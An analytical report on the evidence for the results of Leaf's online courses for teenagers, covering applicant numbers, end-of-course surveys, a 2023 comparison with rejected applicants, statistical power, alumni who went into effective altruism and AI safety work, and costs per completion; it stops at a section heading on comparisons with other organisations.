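# Leaf's courses for teenagers: the evidence on their results and on whether alumni go into AI safety and effective altruism

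## What Leaf does and what it is trying to achieve

Leaf is a nonprofit that runs selective online courses for 15- to 19-year-olds on how to do the most good with their studies and careers. It began in the United Kingdom in 2021 and became a US-registered charity in 2025. Its courses grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. One of its four courses is about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and some alumni have gone into AI safety, which includes research, policy and organising work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

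Most of the figures on Leaf's results come from Leaf itself, often in posts that also ask for money, staff or partners. That is normal for a small charity, and Leaf has published disappointing results as well as good ones. But readers need to know who produced each figure and what it counts, and the way results are counted has changed almost as often as the courses.

### From a week in a college to five weeks online

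In October 2021, a team led by Alex Holness-Tofts ran the pilot, a free eight-day residential called "Building a Better Future". The team contacted about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and offered 16 places. Jamie Harris, who took over the next year, recalled in Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) that he had expected about half to drop out, as often happens with free events, but that all 16 came. Leaf's *7 essays on building a better future* puts attendance at 15. Seven of the participants entered an essay competition afterwards. The judges compared the essays with the median post by a salaried researcher in the field. They thought none quite reached that standard, but gave all seven a prize.

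Harris had taught full-time for three years, worked at a think tank and co-founded a charity that helps people do more for animals. His 2022 residential, at Lady Margaret Hall in Oxford, kept the pilot's format and drew 174 applicants. A pupil who attended wrote in *SG in the Summer*, a school-magazine article, that the residential covered animal welfare and "existential" risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) from AI, biology and climate change. Participants learned to rank such problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are.

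In early 2023 Harris tried online courses, to see whether a cheaper format could keep much of the value. That summer he also ran the most ambitious residential, the Changemakers Fellowship, which was a week in an Oxford college followed by mentoring. In *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf*, Harris (2023) gave three aims for participants: to engage with relevant ideas and opportunities, make informed academic and career choices, and form lasting habits. He and Michael Noetel then compared the people he had accepted with those he had narrowly rejected. The results disappointed him, and he gave up residentials indefinitely.

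Leaf replaced them with five-week online courses, each built around a school subject. A history course in autumn 2023 drew only 153 applications, and Harris was so pessimistic about Leaf's prospects that he applied for other jobs. The next round drew 1,563 applications. In its review, Leaf attributes the increase to a better product, a better website and a TikTok video by alumni that had 100,000 views.

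Jonah Boucher, a former maths and science teacher with a master's degree in education from Harvard, has since taken over as managing director. Harris remains president of the board. He now leads online courses at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the EA community, according to his staff page there, *Jamie Harris*. He also has what his profile calls "very light-touch involvement" as a fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build the EA community and was Leaf's main early funder. Leaf's leadership therefore overlaps with the funders of its field, which matters when a grant is cited as evidence of quality.

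Leaf's newer funding comes from Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic organisation whose stated purpose is "to build a better math talent system in the U.S." Leaf won this funding in 2025, the year it registered in the US. Carina wants to send more children to the frontiers of science and technology, an aim that overlaps with Leaf's but has no special connection with EA or AI safety.

Leaf opened worldwide in winter 2026. Applications came from more than 90 countries, and Leaf accepted students from more than 30. The share of accepted students who enrolled then fell from 92% to 84%, and time zone differences reduced attendance at calls. By September 2026 Non-Trivial, a research programme for teenagers with similar aims, had moved under Leaf's legal entity, though the two still run separate programmes. Boucher works full-time leading both, and Sam, Leaf's head of courses, runs the Leaf side.

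The figures below come from Leaf's review of its pilots up to early 2024 and from its posts on each later cohort. A dash means those posts contain no figure.

| Cohort | Format | Applicants | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Residential | about 70 | 16 |
| Summer 2022 | Residential | 174 | – |
| Early 2023 | Online | 138 | – |
| Summer 2023 | Residential | 755 | about 50 |
| Autumn 2023 | Online | 153 | – |
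| Early 2024 | Online | 1,563 | – |
| Summer 2024 | Online | over 3,500 | about 200 at the top level |
| Summer 2025 | Online | – | 367 students |
| Winter 2026 | Online | 3,901 | 11.2% accepted, 368 enrolled |
| Summer 2026 | Online | 3,580 | 13.5% accepted |

The swings in 2023 and 2024 suggest that applicant numbers depend heavily on format and marketing. Numbers per cohort have also levelled off. Boucher hoped to double the summer 2024 figure in 2025, but each 2026 cohort drew about as many applicants as summer 2024 had, even though applicants from any country were eligible. The two 2026 cohorts together still had about 50% more applicants than the two in 2024. Leaf scheduled a further cohort for 12 October to 22 November 2026 and does not appear to have published any results from it yet.

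### Who gets in and what they do

Harris first advertised for 16- to 18-year-olds. In a comment on Leaf's 2024 review, he explained that he lowered the minimum age to 15 because pupils in Year 11 are choosing their A-levels and might benefit too. Most participants at that time were in Year 12, aged 16 or 17.

Leaf selects for "talent, agency, altruism, and honesty/integrity". According to *Leaf Summer 2026*, an AI-written notice on an EA opportunities board, applicants fill in a form that takes about half an hour and then do a puzzle and personality assessment. Harris reported that 36% of the 2022 participants had the top grade of 9 in all their GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16, compared with 0.6% of pupils nationally.

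For later cohorts, the main measure is a puzzle test from the company SparkWave, which scores people against the general adult population. According to Leaf, the median Fellow in summer 2024 scored at the 95th percentile; the average for students accepted in winter 2026 was the 91st. This difference does not show that the later intake was weaker, because the 2024 Fellows were a smaller share of applicants, and a median and an average can differ considerably when scores cluster near the top of a scale. The scores themselves also call for some caution, since Non-Trivial, which also uses a SparkWave puzzle test, excluded applicants for verified dishonesty for the first time in 2026.

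A course takes about five hours a week for five weeks. Students work through readings and activities in their own time, hand in problem sheets, do a project, hear outside speakers and join a weekly discussion led by a student from a leading university. Each discussion had about five people in 2024. Boucher planned groups of 10 to 30 from 2025, mainly to halve the cost per place. The courses were free in 2024, though Leaf invited parents to donate. Leaf now charges on a sliding scale. Leaf and Non-Trivial's *Do you know exceptional high school students?* gives the typical fee as about $200. Around 40% of students in winter 2026 paid nothing.

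Leaf's flyer for summer 2026 lists four courses. "The Mathematics of Morality" applies quantitative reasoning to ethical decisions. "Biology for a Better Tomorrow" covers how the life sciences can help people and the natural world. "Policy, Power, and Progress", until recently called "History to Shape History", draws on history, philosophy, economics and law. The fourth is "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI".

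The AI course first ran in February and March 2024. Unlike Leaf's other courses, which start from a school subject, it starts from a problem in the world. *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, Leaf's listing for that first run, offered teenagers the skills "to steer cutting-edge AI technology toward benefits for humanity". It also offered Oxford-style tutorials, talks by professionals who work on existential risks from AI, and help with university applications and interviews. Alumni could compete for up to £1,000 and a mentor for their own project, or study further in a special cohort of AI Safety Fundamentals, a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact.

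Harris put much less effort into the AI curriculum than into the others, partly to test how little work adding a course could take. The maths course had five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course, so roughly 240 of the 1,563 applications were for AI. 68% of the AI Fellows signed up for a follow-up, compared with 32% in the other two courses. Some of those follow-ups were other Leaf courses, including the maths one, so the 68% shows interest in continuing but is only weak evidence of commitment to AI safety.

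### Fellows, Finalists and Independent Learners

Leaf has used the same words for different groups of people, and a careless comparison between years can go badly wrong.

In 2024, Leaf gave the most support to *Fellows*, roughly the top 7% of applicants. *Finalists* were one level below them. Everyone else who met the age and residence rules could be an *Independent Learner* and work through the material alone. About 250 Fellows, 250 Finalists and 1,200 Independent Learners completed a course that year.

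In 2025, "Fellow" came to mean one of the roughly 1% of original applicants whom Leaf picked for further support after the course. In 2026, a "Finalist" is anyone accepted onto the course with live discussions. A 2024 Fellow is therefore most comparable to a 2026 Finalist, though Leaf now admits a larger share of applicants. Non-Trivial also has Fellows, who do a mentored research project over the summer.

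"Completion" also has more than one meaning in Leaf's figures. Its total of over 1,600 completions for 2024 includes anyone who got through five or more hours of content, while a certificate in winter 2026 took at least 25 hours. The certificate rates may not be comparable with each other either. Non-Trivial and Leaf put completion at 87% in winter 2026 and 76% in summer. The winter rate is a share of those who enrolled, but the summer rate may be a share of those accepted, since 364 certificates at 76% implies a base of about 480, almost exactly the number accepted. If so, the comparable winter rate is about 73%, and completion did not fall.

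### The theory of change

A theory of change is a charity's account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. Leaf's starts from the argument, made in Leaf's review, that schools push clever teenagers to get into university and prove how clever they are, but give them little help in thinking about what to use their abilities for. Meanwhile, these teenagers are already choosing degrees, internships and projects. Harris also claims that many of the world's most pressing problems are short of talented applicants and entrepreneurs.

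Leaf's plan is to find able and altruistic teenagers early, change what they know and value, influence their choice of degree and career, pass them on to further programmes, and eventually see them do useful work. In *Leaf Courses*, a funding appeal, Boucher called each of these steps "a bet or assumption". Each step also depends on the ones before it, so a course that moves a student at 17 but is forgotten by 19 adds nothing to the useful work Leaf hopes for.

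Leaf's evidence is strongest on finding people. Grades and puzzle scores are direct evidence of ability. Leaf also seems to reach many students early. Half of the winter 2026 Finalists told Leaf they had had no contact in the previous three months with EA, Non-Trivial, the careers charity 80,000 Hours or the blog Astral Codex Ten, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours with such sources. Altruism is harder to judge from an application form, because applicants can guess what the form rewards.

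The evidence on changes in knowledge and values comes from participant surveys and the 2023 comparison with rejected applicants. The surveys also ask about degrees and careers, which Leaf openly sets out to influence. The lesson list for its free course on choosing a degree has 103 items. It starts with what a student wants from a degree, then covers the cost of saving a life and the moral claims of future generations and animals, and ends with advice such as "Start STEM-y and broaden later" and help with the personal statement. Finding out whether students take the advice requires a follow-up a year or more later, because students who change their plans may not carry them out.

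Referrals and enrolments elsewhere are evidence on whether Leaf's students go on to other programmes. Counts of alumni in jobs, research posts and student groups come closest to measuring the final goal, but they are limited by how little time has passed. Someone who was 17 in the early 2024 courses is now 19 or 20 and probably still a student. The alumni most likely to have finished a degree attended the first two residentials, a format Leaf no longer runs.

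It is hard to know what to compare any of these figures with. The *counterfactual effect* of a programme is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without it. Suppose a girl takes the AI course at 17 and joins a university AI safety group at 18. If she would have joined at 18 anyway, the course made no difference to that step. If she would otherwise have joined at 20, the course led her to join two years earlier.

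A *selection effect* is a difference in outcomes that arises because a programme picked people who would have done well anyway. Leaf accepted about one applicant in eight in 2026 and chose them for talent and altruism, so its alumni should outdo their classmates on both even if the courses taught them nothing. Applicants also select themselves, since a teenager who answers an advertisement for a course on the dangers of AI is already curious about the subject. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place removes much of both problems, and Harris and Noetel attempted this in 2023.

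## What participants reported, and the one comparison with rejected applicants

Most of Leaf's public evidence that its courses change what people think or plan comes from surveys of its students at the end of each course. Leaf also followed up applicants it had turned down, but only once, in 2023.

### Satisfaction

When Leaf asked the Fellows of early 2024 how likely they were to recommend their course, they gave an average of 9.0 out of 10. The averages for 2026 were 8.6 in winter and 8.7 in summer. The 2026 figures come from a broader intake, which makes the drop hard to interpret.

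In its 2024 review, Leaf reports scores equal to or higher than those of EA Global, the main EA conference series, and MATS, a research programme that trains people for AI safety. Non-Trivial's two programmes scored 8.8 and 9.2 in 2026. If nearly every programme in the field scores about 9, a funder cannot use the scores to distinguish a course that changes people's careers from one that clever people simply enjoy for a few weeks.

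The 2024 scores were high for every course, even the AI one, which had taken Harris the least work. He took this to mean that Leaf could add new courses quickly. It may also mean that students were rating each other's company, the speakers and the pleasure of getting in, and that the scores would barely fall if the teaching got worse.

### Changed plans and changed views

Questions about plans and views measure Leaf's aims more directly. According to Boucher, most of the 2024 Fellows reported changes to their career plans, and most reported changes to their views about the world's most important problems. He gave no percentages or response rate. Students in the winter 2026 cohort rated "career plans changed" on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.1, up from 4.7 in the previous cohort, and nearly half answered above 5. In the winter 2026 cohort, 82.5% said their views on the most pressing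 global problems had shifted.

The average answer on careers was slightly below 5.5, the midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale, and more than half the students chose 5 or lower. This does not mean the courses have lost influence since 2024. Boucher's "majority" seems to include anyone who reported a change, however small, and a student who answers 3 on the later scale may well be reporting a small change too.

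Leaf presents the rise from 4.7 to 5.1 as growth in its influence on careers. It also suggests that the score may have risen because fewer of the winter students arrived set on a single degree, which left them more room to change their plans. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 students answered in winter and 250 in the cohort before, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the average) of 2.5 points. The average scores of two equally influential courses would then differ by 0.4 points or more about 6% of the time.

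In summer 2025 Leaf asked students to rate 13 causes before and after the course. The average rating for risks from AI rose from 3.29 to 3.61, and the rating for pandemics and other biological risks rose from 2.97 to 3.53. Human rights fell from 4.14 to 3.92, and poverty and health in low- and middle-income countries, a long-standing EA concern, fell from 3.95 to 3.77. At the end of the course, students still rated human rights above both AI and biological risks. Their agreement that people who want to do good should follow evidence over emotional preference hardly changed, but it already averaged about 6 out of 7 at the start, which left little room for a rise.

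Only 119 of the 367 students on the course that summer, about a third, completed the final survey. Those who had lost interest were probably the least likely to answer. Those who did answer had reasons to be generous. They were teenagers writing to the people who had just taught them, they knew what kind of answer the organisers would like, and some may have hoped that Leaf would pick them for further support.

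A few of Leaf's findings come closer to measuring behaviour. In early 2023 Harris ran an online programme about choosing a degree and concluded that it affected degree choices, though he published no figures. A year later, 32% of the Fellows on the history course proposed an independent project to do afterwards, which takes more effort than answering a survey question.

The surveys don't show how long any of this lasts, and Leaf's early experience gives some reason for doubt. Participants in the 2022 residential seemed to change their minds about which problems matter most, and a few soon got involved in ways Harris had not expected. But he wrote in Leaf's review that longer-term engagement "was disappointing". In his appeal for 2025 funding, Boucher promised longer-term data on behaviour from surveys early that year. Leaf's announcements about its later cohorts include examples of what alumni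 have done, but no results from such a survey.

### Completion rates

Completion is a more reliable measure than satisfaction, because students may give good ratings out of politeness. In winter 2026, 320 of the 368 students who enrolled (87%) earned a certificate, up from 68% in the previous cohort. Leaf reports that completion rose by at least ten percentage points in every course, and that the share of students who handed in one to three of the five activities and then stopped fell from 25% to 8%. It credits clearer communication with students and a smoother system for submissions and feedback.

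Some of the improvement in completion may have come from a change in who enrolled. A smaller share of accepted students took up their places than before, and those who declined may have been more likely to drop out. Among all accepted students, completion rose from about 63% to 73%, which is still a clear improvement but only a little over half as large as the rise among those who enrolled. Leaf also replaced voluntary donations with sliding-scale fees that winter, and families who have paid may be keener for their child to finish.

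Leaf did not say which group summer's 76% was calculated from, but it was probably everyone accepted. If it was only those who enrolled, then 99% of accepted students enrolled, a surprisingly large rise from 84% in winter. If 84% had enrolled in summer too, about 406 students would have started and 90% of them would have finished.

High completion rates make the end-of-course surveys somewhat more trustworthy, because fewer unhappy students drop out before Leaf surveys them. But even if every student answered, Leaf would not know what they would have thought and done without the course.

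### The 2023 comparison

Harris tried to find that out with the Changemakers Fellowship. Before it began, he had been mainly uncertain whether Leaf's residentials could attract truly exceptional people and whether they could get them to engage over the long term with the question of how to do the most good. There were about 15 applicants for each place, so many of those rejected must have been nearly as strong as those accepted. Three months after the residential, Harris and Noetel compared the accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected, controlling statistically for differences between the groups.

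The method relies on selectors being close to guessing near the cut-off, even if they can tell an excellent application from a poor one. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which often changed by a point or more on a ten-point scale between the first impression and the later assessment. The two people who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

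Harris called the study an experiment, but Leaf chose who got a place, whereas a true experiment would have assigned places at random. Leaf preferred every accepted applicant to every rejected one, in some cases probably by a wide margin, and statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences. If Leaf was at all good at choosing applicants, the remaining bias probably made the programme look more effective than it was.

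Even so, Harris described the results as "disappointing". He saw some evidence of positive changes, but thought one might hope for more given the resources. He judged that the 2023 residential had been less useful to each participant than the 2022 one, and guessed that it was about a third as cost-effective, even though he had more experience, had a track record that helped with marketing, and had spent more time on the programme. He thought some of his changes to the format had helped a bit and others had made it worse.

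The estimate of one-third is shaky. Harris introduced the comparison with rejected applicants because he wanted a more rigorous evaluation, so he had probably tested this programme harder than the 2022 residential. The residential might also have disappointed him if he had tested it in the same way.

The choice of participants may also have limited how much the week-long Oxford residential changed them. Harris later concluded that Leaf's online programmes or Non-Trivial had already identified some of the most promising participants and given them comparable value.

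After seeing the results, Harris indefinitely stopped planning residentials. Leaf had raised its 2023 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund for a more expensive model, so the money lasted longer on the cheaper online one. Boucher was still running Leaf mostly on that grant when he appealed for money for 2025.

Leaf compared its participants with rejected applicants and acted on the result, even though it was unwelcome. Few organisations in this field have done as much to test themselves. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, not including Leaf, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims.

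Leaf's review gives the study's conclusion but not the number of people in each group, the response rates, the outcomes or the size of the differences. Harris offered readers a 50-page internal document on request, but told a commenter that he could not share all of it publicly "for various reasons". Boucher also offered readers a 35-page report on the 2024 programmes in his fundraising post, *Leaf's past successes and uncertain future*. Leaf has since released public data documents on its summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts, but it does not appear to have published a fuller account of the 2023 study.

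### What a study of this size can detect

The residential had about 50 places, so the accepted group cannot have been much larger than that. The calculations below illustrate what a group of that size implies and do not come from Harris and Noetel.

Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for false alarms and *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference in averages that meets this standard is roughly

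2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

With 50 people per group, the smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect is 0.56 standard deviations. A programme would have to move its average participant ahead of about 71% of the comparison group, which is a large effect to expect from one week and some mentoring. If only 35 people in each group replied, the figure would rise to 0.67. If the application data accounted for half the variation in people's later answers, controlling for it would lower the figure to about 0.40 with 50 people per group.

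Rare outcomes are much harder to study. Suppose that 4% of applicants would enter a field such as AI safety without the programme, and 8% with it. Most funders would be delighted with a programme that doubled the rate. In groups of 50, though, it means four people against two, which no one could distinguish from luck. The number needed in each group for 80% power is about

2.8² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550.

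With only 50 per group, the programme would have to raise the rate from 4% to about 22%.

A 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which Thomas-Walters names as the closest example she could find in EA, had the same difficulty. They followed people attending the regional EAGx conferences and a control group, and found no statistically significant differences. But with about 40 people per group, they had only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. They would have needed around 200 per group for an 80% chance.

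The 2023 result therefore doesn't settle whether the residential did very little or could have helped two or three people a great deal. Harris could justify stopping without proving that the effect was zero, since a modest average benefit might not have been worth the price of a residential.

Some people who run such programmes think this kind of comparison focuses on the wrong people. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, told Thomas-Walters that its courses are mostly for the best three participants in a group of about 15. Applicants who just missed a place are a poor match for those three. Thomas-Walters argued in the same discussion that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cut-off. Leaf has published nothing that would settle this for teenagers,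 who have had less time to find the field on their own.

### Applying the result to the online courses

The Changemakers Fellowship was held in person for 16- to 18-year-olds in the UK, whereas students now take Leaf's courses at home, in many countries. The online courses cost much less per student, so a smaller effect could justify them. Half of the winter 2026 Finalists reported no recent contact with EA or related sources, so a course may have more room to influence students.

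In Harris's surveys in autumn 2023, students on the five-week online history course reported changes to their university and career plans about as often as the residential's participants had. They reported larger increases in their interest in EA and in their support for improving the long-term future. Harris found this promising because the online course cost less. But the residential had done poorly against a comparison group despite its participants' similar reports about their plans. The online course may simply have matched a weak programme, or the survey questions may not distinguish weak programmes from strong ones well.

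Leaf is now large enough to run a much better study. It accepted about 920 applicants across the two 2026 cohorts and rejected more than 6,500. If six in ten of the accepted applicants and a similar number of those who narrowly missed out answered a later survey, Leaf would have the 550 people per group that the example requires.

The main obstacle is that many rejected applicants take the course anyway, as Independent Learners. In 2026, 657 people completed a course this way in winter and 470 in summer, about 17% of those rejected. The share could well be higher among applicants who were narrowly rejected, since they are probably keener than most. A comparison would then mainly measure what the live discussions and feedback add to the course material, and would miss much of the effect of the material itself.

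If 30% of the near-misses finished a course alone and benefited as much as the accepted students, 5.2% of the comparison group in the earlier example would enter the field instead of 4%. The study would then need about 1,230 people per group instead of 550. Dropping the Independent Learners from the analysis would create a new bias, because the remaining near-misses would tend to be less motivated.

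A lottery for borderline applicants would remove the selection effect. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post worried that this would be unfair to strong candidates, who could lose their places to chance. Another replied that rankings near the cut-off are mostly noise and that applicants could agree to the rules in advance. For Leaf, a lottery would still measure only the benefit of the live course over studying alone. To measure the effect of the whole course, Leaf would have to withhold the material from applicants who lost the lottery, at least for a time.

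## What alumni went on to do, and what it cost

Leaf publishes counts of what its alumni have done, but it has no comparison group to help estimate how many would have done the same without Leaf. How much students already knew about effective altruism when they applied is one clue.

### What students knew before they arrived

In 2023 Harris asked students offered places on the Changemakers Fellowship and the autumn history course whether they had heard of effective altruism before they heard of the programme. Of the 120 who filled in the form, 63 said yes. The share was 67% for the residential fellowship and 41% for the history course.

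In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023), Harris sorted the 63 students' written answers by where each had first heard of EA or, if the order was unclear, by which source seemed to matter most. The most common source was Leaf itself, with 14 students, followed by Non-Trivial with seven. Five students named a class or teacher, four a school or other club, four the philosopher Peter Singer, and only one 80,000 Hours. When Harris counted every source a student named, friends came second to Leaf, with 13 mentions.

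Students who had heard of EA through an earlier Leaf programme therefore counted as having heard of it already. Another 13 of the 63 gave no usable answer or seemed to misunderstand the question. The remaining 36, or 30% of all 120, had clearly come across EA some other way first. The numbers are small, and a commenter calculated that if seven of the 63 named a source, anywhere from 5% to 21% of a larger population might name it.

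The winter 2026 finding that half of Finalists had no recent contact with EA is not comparable with this, because it covers only the previous three months and a few named sources. A student who had read Singer a year earlier could be in that half.

Both surveys indicate that Leaf does more than attract teenagers who are already committed. But many of its students would probably have met the same ideas later. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it as important in getting them involved, though hardly any of Harris's teenagers had found EA through it. More than half of the Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni who report a university place are at an Ivy League or global top-ten university, where EA and AI safety groups are often active. Kairos, a nonprofit, supported 65 organisers of AI safety groups at 51 universities in its autumn 2025 round. Leaf's most likely benefit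 to a student bound for Oxford or Berkeley may be a head start of a year or two.

Leaf has not published how many of the alumni who later took roles in the field already knew about EA when they applied. If most did, the figure for the whole cohort would overstate how much Leaf contributed to their careers.

### Follow-up courses, placements and referrals

In early 2024, 68% of AI Fellows signed up for a follow-up course. Leaf gave no figure for how many finished.

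In December 2023, Harris began a small pilot of online work experience for six participants, mostly Changemakers Fellows whom he invited directly. He found hosts easily but had more trouble getting the placements going. Six organisations signed up after he posted a form in the online workspace of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and two of the roughly five he approached himself also agreed. By May 2024, Leaf counted one placement as a clear success for both the intern and the host. Another seemed slightly harmful to the host, a third had paused or stopped early, and a fourth never started. The remaining two interns, both at one organisation, were only just beginning. Harris concluded that it would be hard to run such placements as an organised cohort.

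Leaf has had more success referring students to Non-Trivial. After the winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 graduates (about 13% of those who earned a certificate) to Non-Trivial's spring research programme. Twenty had not applied to Non-Trivial on their own. Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23 but accepted them after they did well at Leaf.

Those 23 are some of the better evidence that Leaf changes what happens to students afterwards. Either the course improved them, or five weeks of work revealed an ability that Non-Trivial had missed in their applications. The 20 who had not applied are weaker evidence, since some might have found Non-Trivial later. Non-Trivial was also hardly independent of Leaf, since the two organisations were already sharing resources and had advertised a direct route from one to the other in *Opportunities for exceptional high school students*.

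By September 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial had referred alumni to outside organisations more than 1,500 times that year. Only about 1,200 people had finished their supported programmes in that time, so the total must include earlier alumni, repeat referrals or both. Leaf and Non-Trivial have not said how many referrals led to an acceptance. Referrals can far outnumber the placements they lead to. Since 2023, 80,000 Hours has carried out 491 searches on behalf of employers, each producing a list of promising candidates, and it knows of about 24 placements in which its search made some difference.

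The newsletter figures are even weaker evidence about careers. Leaf and Non-Trivial brought more than 15,000 subscriptions to six organisations in 2026 through a question on their application forms. One applicant can subscribe to several newsletters, and most applicants never get a place, so the total mainly measures how many teenagers apply and would be much the same if the courses had no effect.

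Leaf valued the roughly 7,000 subscriptions from its winter applicants at $32,000 to $75,000, or about $5 to $11 each. That may be a fair guess at what the six organisations that gained the subscribers would otherwise spend on marketing. But one of them, 80,000 Hours, cut back its paid advertising in 2025 after finding that the ads did not attract especially promising users as cheaply as it had hoped. Leaf's applicants may be a better audience than people who click on ads, though neither organisation has published a comparison.

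Leaf and Non-Trivial also send alumni monthly newsletters, which produce more than 2,000 clicks a month on opportunities. In 2024 the 80,000 Hours job board had about 960,000 clicks on vacancies, and the charity knew of 142 people who had found a position through it, though it thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. At those rates, the newsletters' 24,000 clicks a year would lead to between four and eleven placements. Teenagers are probably clicking on courses and competitions that are easier to get into than jobs, so the number of acceptances could be much higher, but each would be a smaller step than getting a job.

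### The 40 alumni in effective altruism and AI safety

In September 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial announced that they had mapped what more than 500 recent alumni went on to do. They also counted more than 40 alumni who had been staff, organisers or fellows at an EA or AI safety organisation. This is the most direct public evidence on whether alumni enter the field.

The organisations on the list range from research fellowships to a campaign group. MATS, ERA and Pivotal run research fellowships for people hoping to work on AI safety or governance. SPAR, run by Kairos, is a part-time, remote fellowship that matches aspiring researchers with experts; its autumn 2025 round had 309 participants. Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems safe, the AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, Encode works on AI policy, and PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems.

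About half of the 15 organisations named work mainly on something other than AI. For example, SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity work to prevent pandemics, ALLFED works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, and Giving What We Can tries to persuade people to donate more. The list also includes student EA groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, Bristol, Edinburgh and Warwick.

The total of 40 combines Leaf's alumni with Non-Trivial's, so 8% (40 out of 500) is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a Leaf student will go into this work. Non-Trivial's alumni could easily account for most of the 40, because its mentored projects are closer to the work of a research fellowship. Leaf and Non-Trivial have not given separate totals for each organisation, course, cause or type of role, so it is impossible to tell how many people took Leaf's AI course and then went into AI safety.

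Which alumni were mapped matters just as much, but Leaf and Non-Trivial have not explained how they chose the 500, or whether all of the 40 are among them. The published completion figures imply that more than 2,000 people have finished one of their supported programmes, not counting Independent Learners. If alumni with impressive profiles were easier to find, the mapped group would be more successful than the rest. If no one outside that group had a relevant role, the share of all alumni with one would be below 2%. The true share could be higher or lower, because some alumni will have taken up roles without telling anyone, and others have finished several programmes and may be counted more than once in the completion figures.

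Non-Trivial's earlier alumni survey is more transparent. *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* gives a response rate of 36% (164 of 454 people). It also shows how much a combined figure can depend on which groups it includes. Among those with a university place, 67% of the 2023 Fellows were going to an Ivy League or top-ten university, compared with 20% of the 2024 finalists, though the second figure comes from only 20 people. Response bias affects older programmes too. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 people who answered a 2025 MATS survey were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

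A student who helps run a university group counts as having a role, just as a full-time researcher at Redwood does. Both may be doing useful work, but only the researcher has a career in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled the profiles of over 600 participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. He chose these nine because he thought they could lead directly to a job. He found that more than 10% of the people had gone on to do another fellowship, and he estimated that 80% of fellowship alumni were working in AI safety. A Leaf alumnus who reaches one of these fellowships therefore has a good chance of staying in the field. SPAR was not among the nine, but Clay found 13 links between it and MATS, as many as between any two programmes, which suggests that people often use one as a step to the other.

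Leaf and Non-Trivial also list publications, olympiad medals and dozens of grants and scholarships, including Fulbright and Goldwater awards. Many of these reward general academic ability, which both organisations select for. They show that the programmes find exceptional students, but are poor evidence that the programmes changed what anyone went on to do.

The 8% could also prove too low, since most of the 684 people who finished Leaf's supported courses in 2026 are probably still at school. Counting the students who took Leaf's online courses in 2024 again in 2029, including those who had gone into something else, would be far more informative than the present count.

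### What the courses cost

Leaf's early 2024 courses cost about £30,000. Leaf gave this as about £250 for each of the roughly 120 people who completed as Fellows, or £40 for each of the roughly 750 who completed at any level. Both figures divide the whole sum, so they don't show how much Leaf spent on each Fellow or each Independent Learner. Almost all the money probably went on the live courses, since letting one more person read the material costs next to nothing. The £40 figure falls whenever more people complete the course alone, even if Leaf does nothing differently.

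Leaf reported that in summer 2025 it taught about twice as many students as the summer before, at half the net cost to grant-makers. It did not make clear whether the total cost had halved or only the cost per student. "Net" means after parents' contributions, so the cost to grant-makers would fall if parents gave more, even if the course was no cheaper to run. Larger discussion groups probably also lowered the cost, as Boucher had planned. Leaf also gave a cost of about $142 per Fellow that year, but this covered only the extra support that the 2025 Fellows received after the course, so it is not comparable with the earlier £250.

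Since then, Leaf has reported its tuition income and surplus for each cohort. The 2026 costs in the table are tuition income minus surplus.

| Cohort | Cost of running it | Paid by parents | Completions | Cost per completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about £30,000 | £5,600 | about 120 Fellows | £250 |
| Winter 2026 | about $35,000 | $45,000 | 320 certificates | $109 |
| Summer 2026 | about $40,000 | $59,000 | 364 certificates | $110 |

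Leaf describes its winter certificates as having "effectively zero net cost", which is true in that grant-makers did not have to pay for the cohort itself. Parents paid instead, at about $109 per certificate. Roughly 210 families paid something that winter, an average of just over $200 each.

The two cohorts made a surplus of about $29,000 before Leaf's general running costs. Those costs include writing courses, training facilitators, insurance, legal work and presumably most of the salaries of the people in charge. Leaf has not published a full budget for 2026, but Boucher's appeal for 2025 gives a rough idea of the scale. He asked for $90,000, mainly to pay for more of his own time and for part-time contractors. Adding that sum to the 2026 costs would turn the surplus into a loss of about $61,000, which a grant would have to cover. It would also add about $130 to the cost of each of the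 year's 684 certificates, though Leaf would still be cheap.

Non-Trivial is more expensive than Leaf. It spent about $300,000 on its two 2026 programmes, which had 542 completions, or about $550 per completion. That figure may include costs that Leaf's leaves out. Dividing Leaf's costs by the 40 alumni would still give a misleading cost per career, because some of them went through Non-Trivial.

### Comparisons with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism

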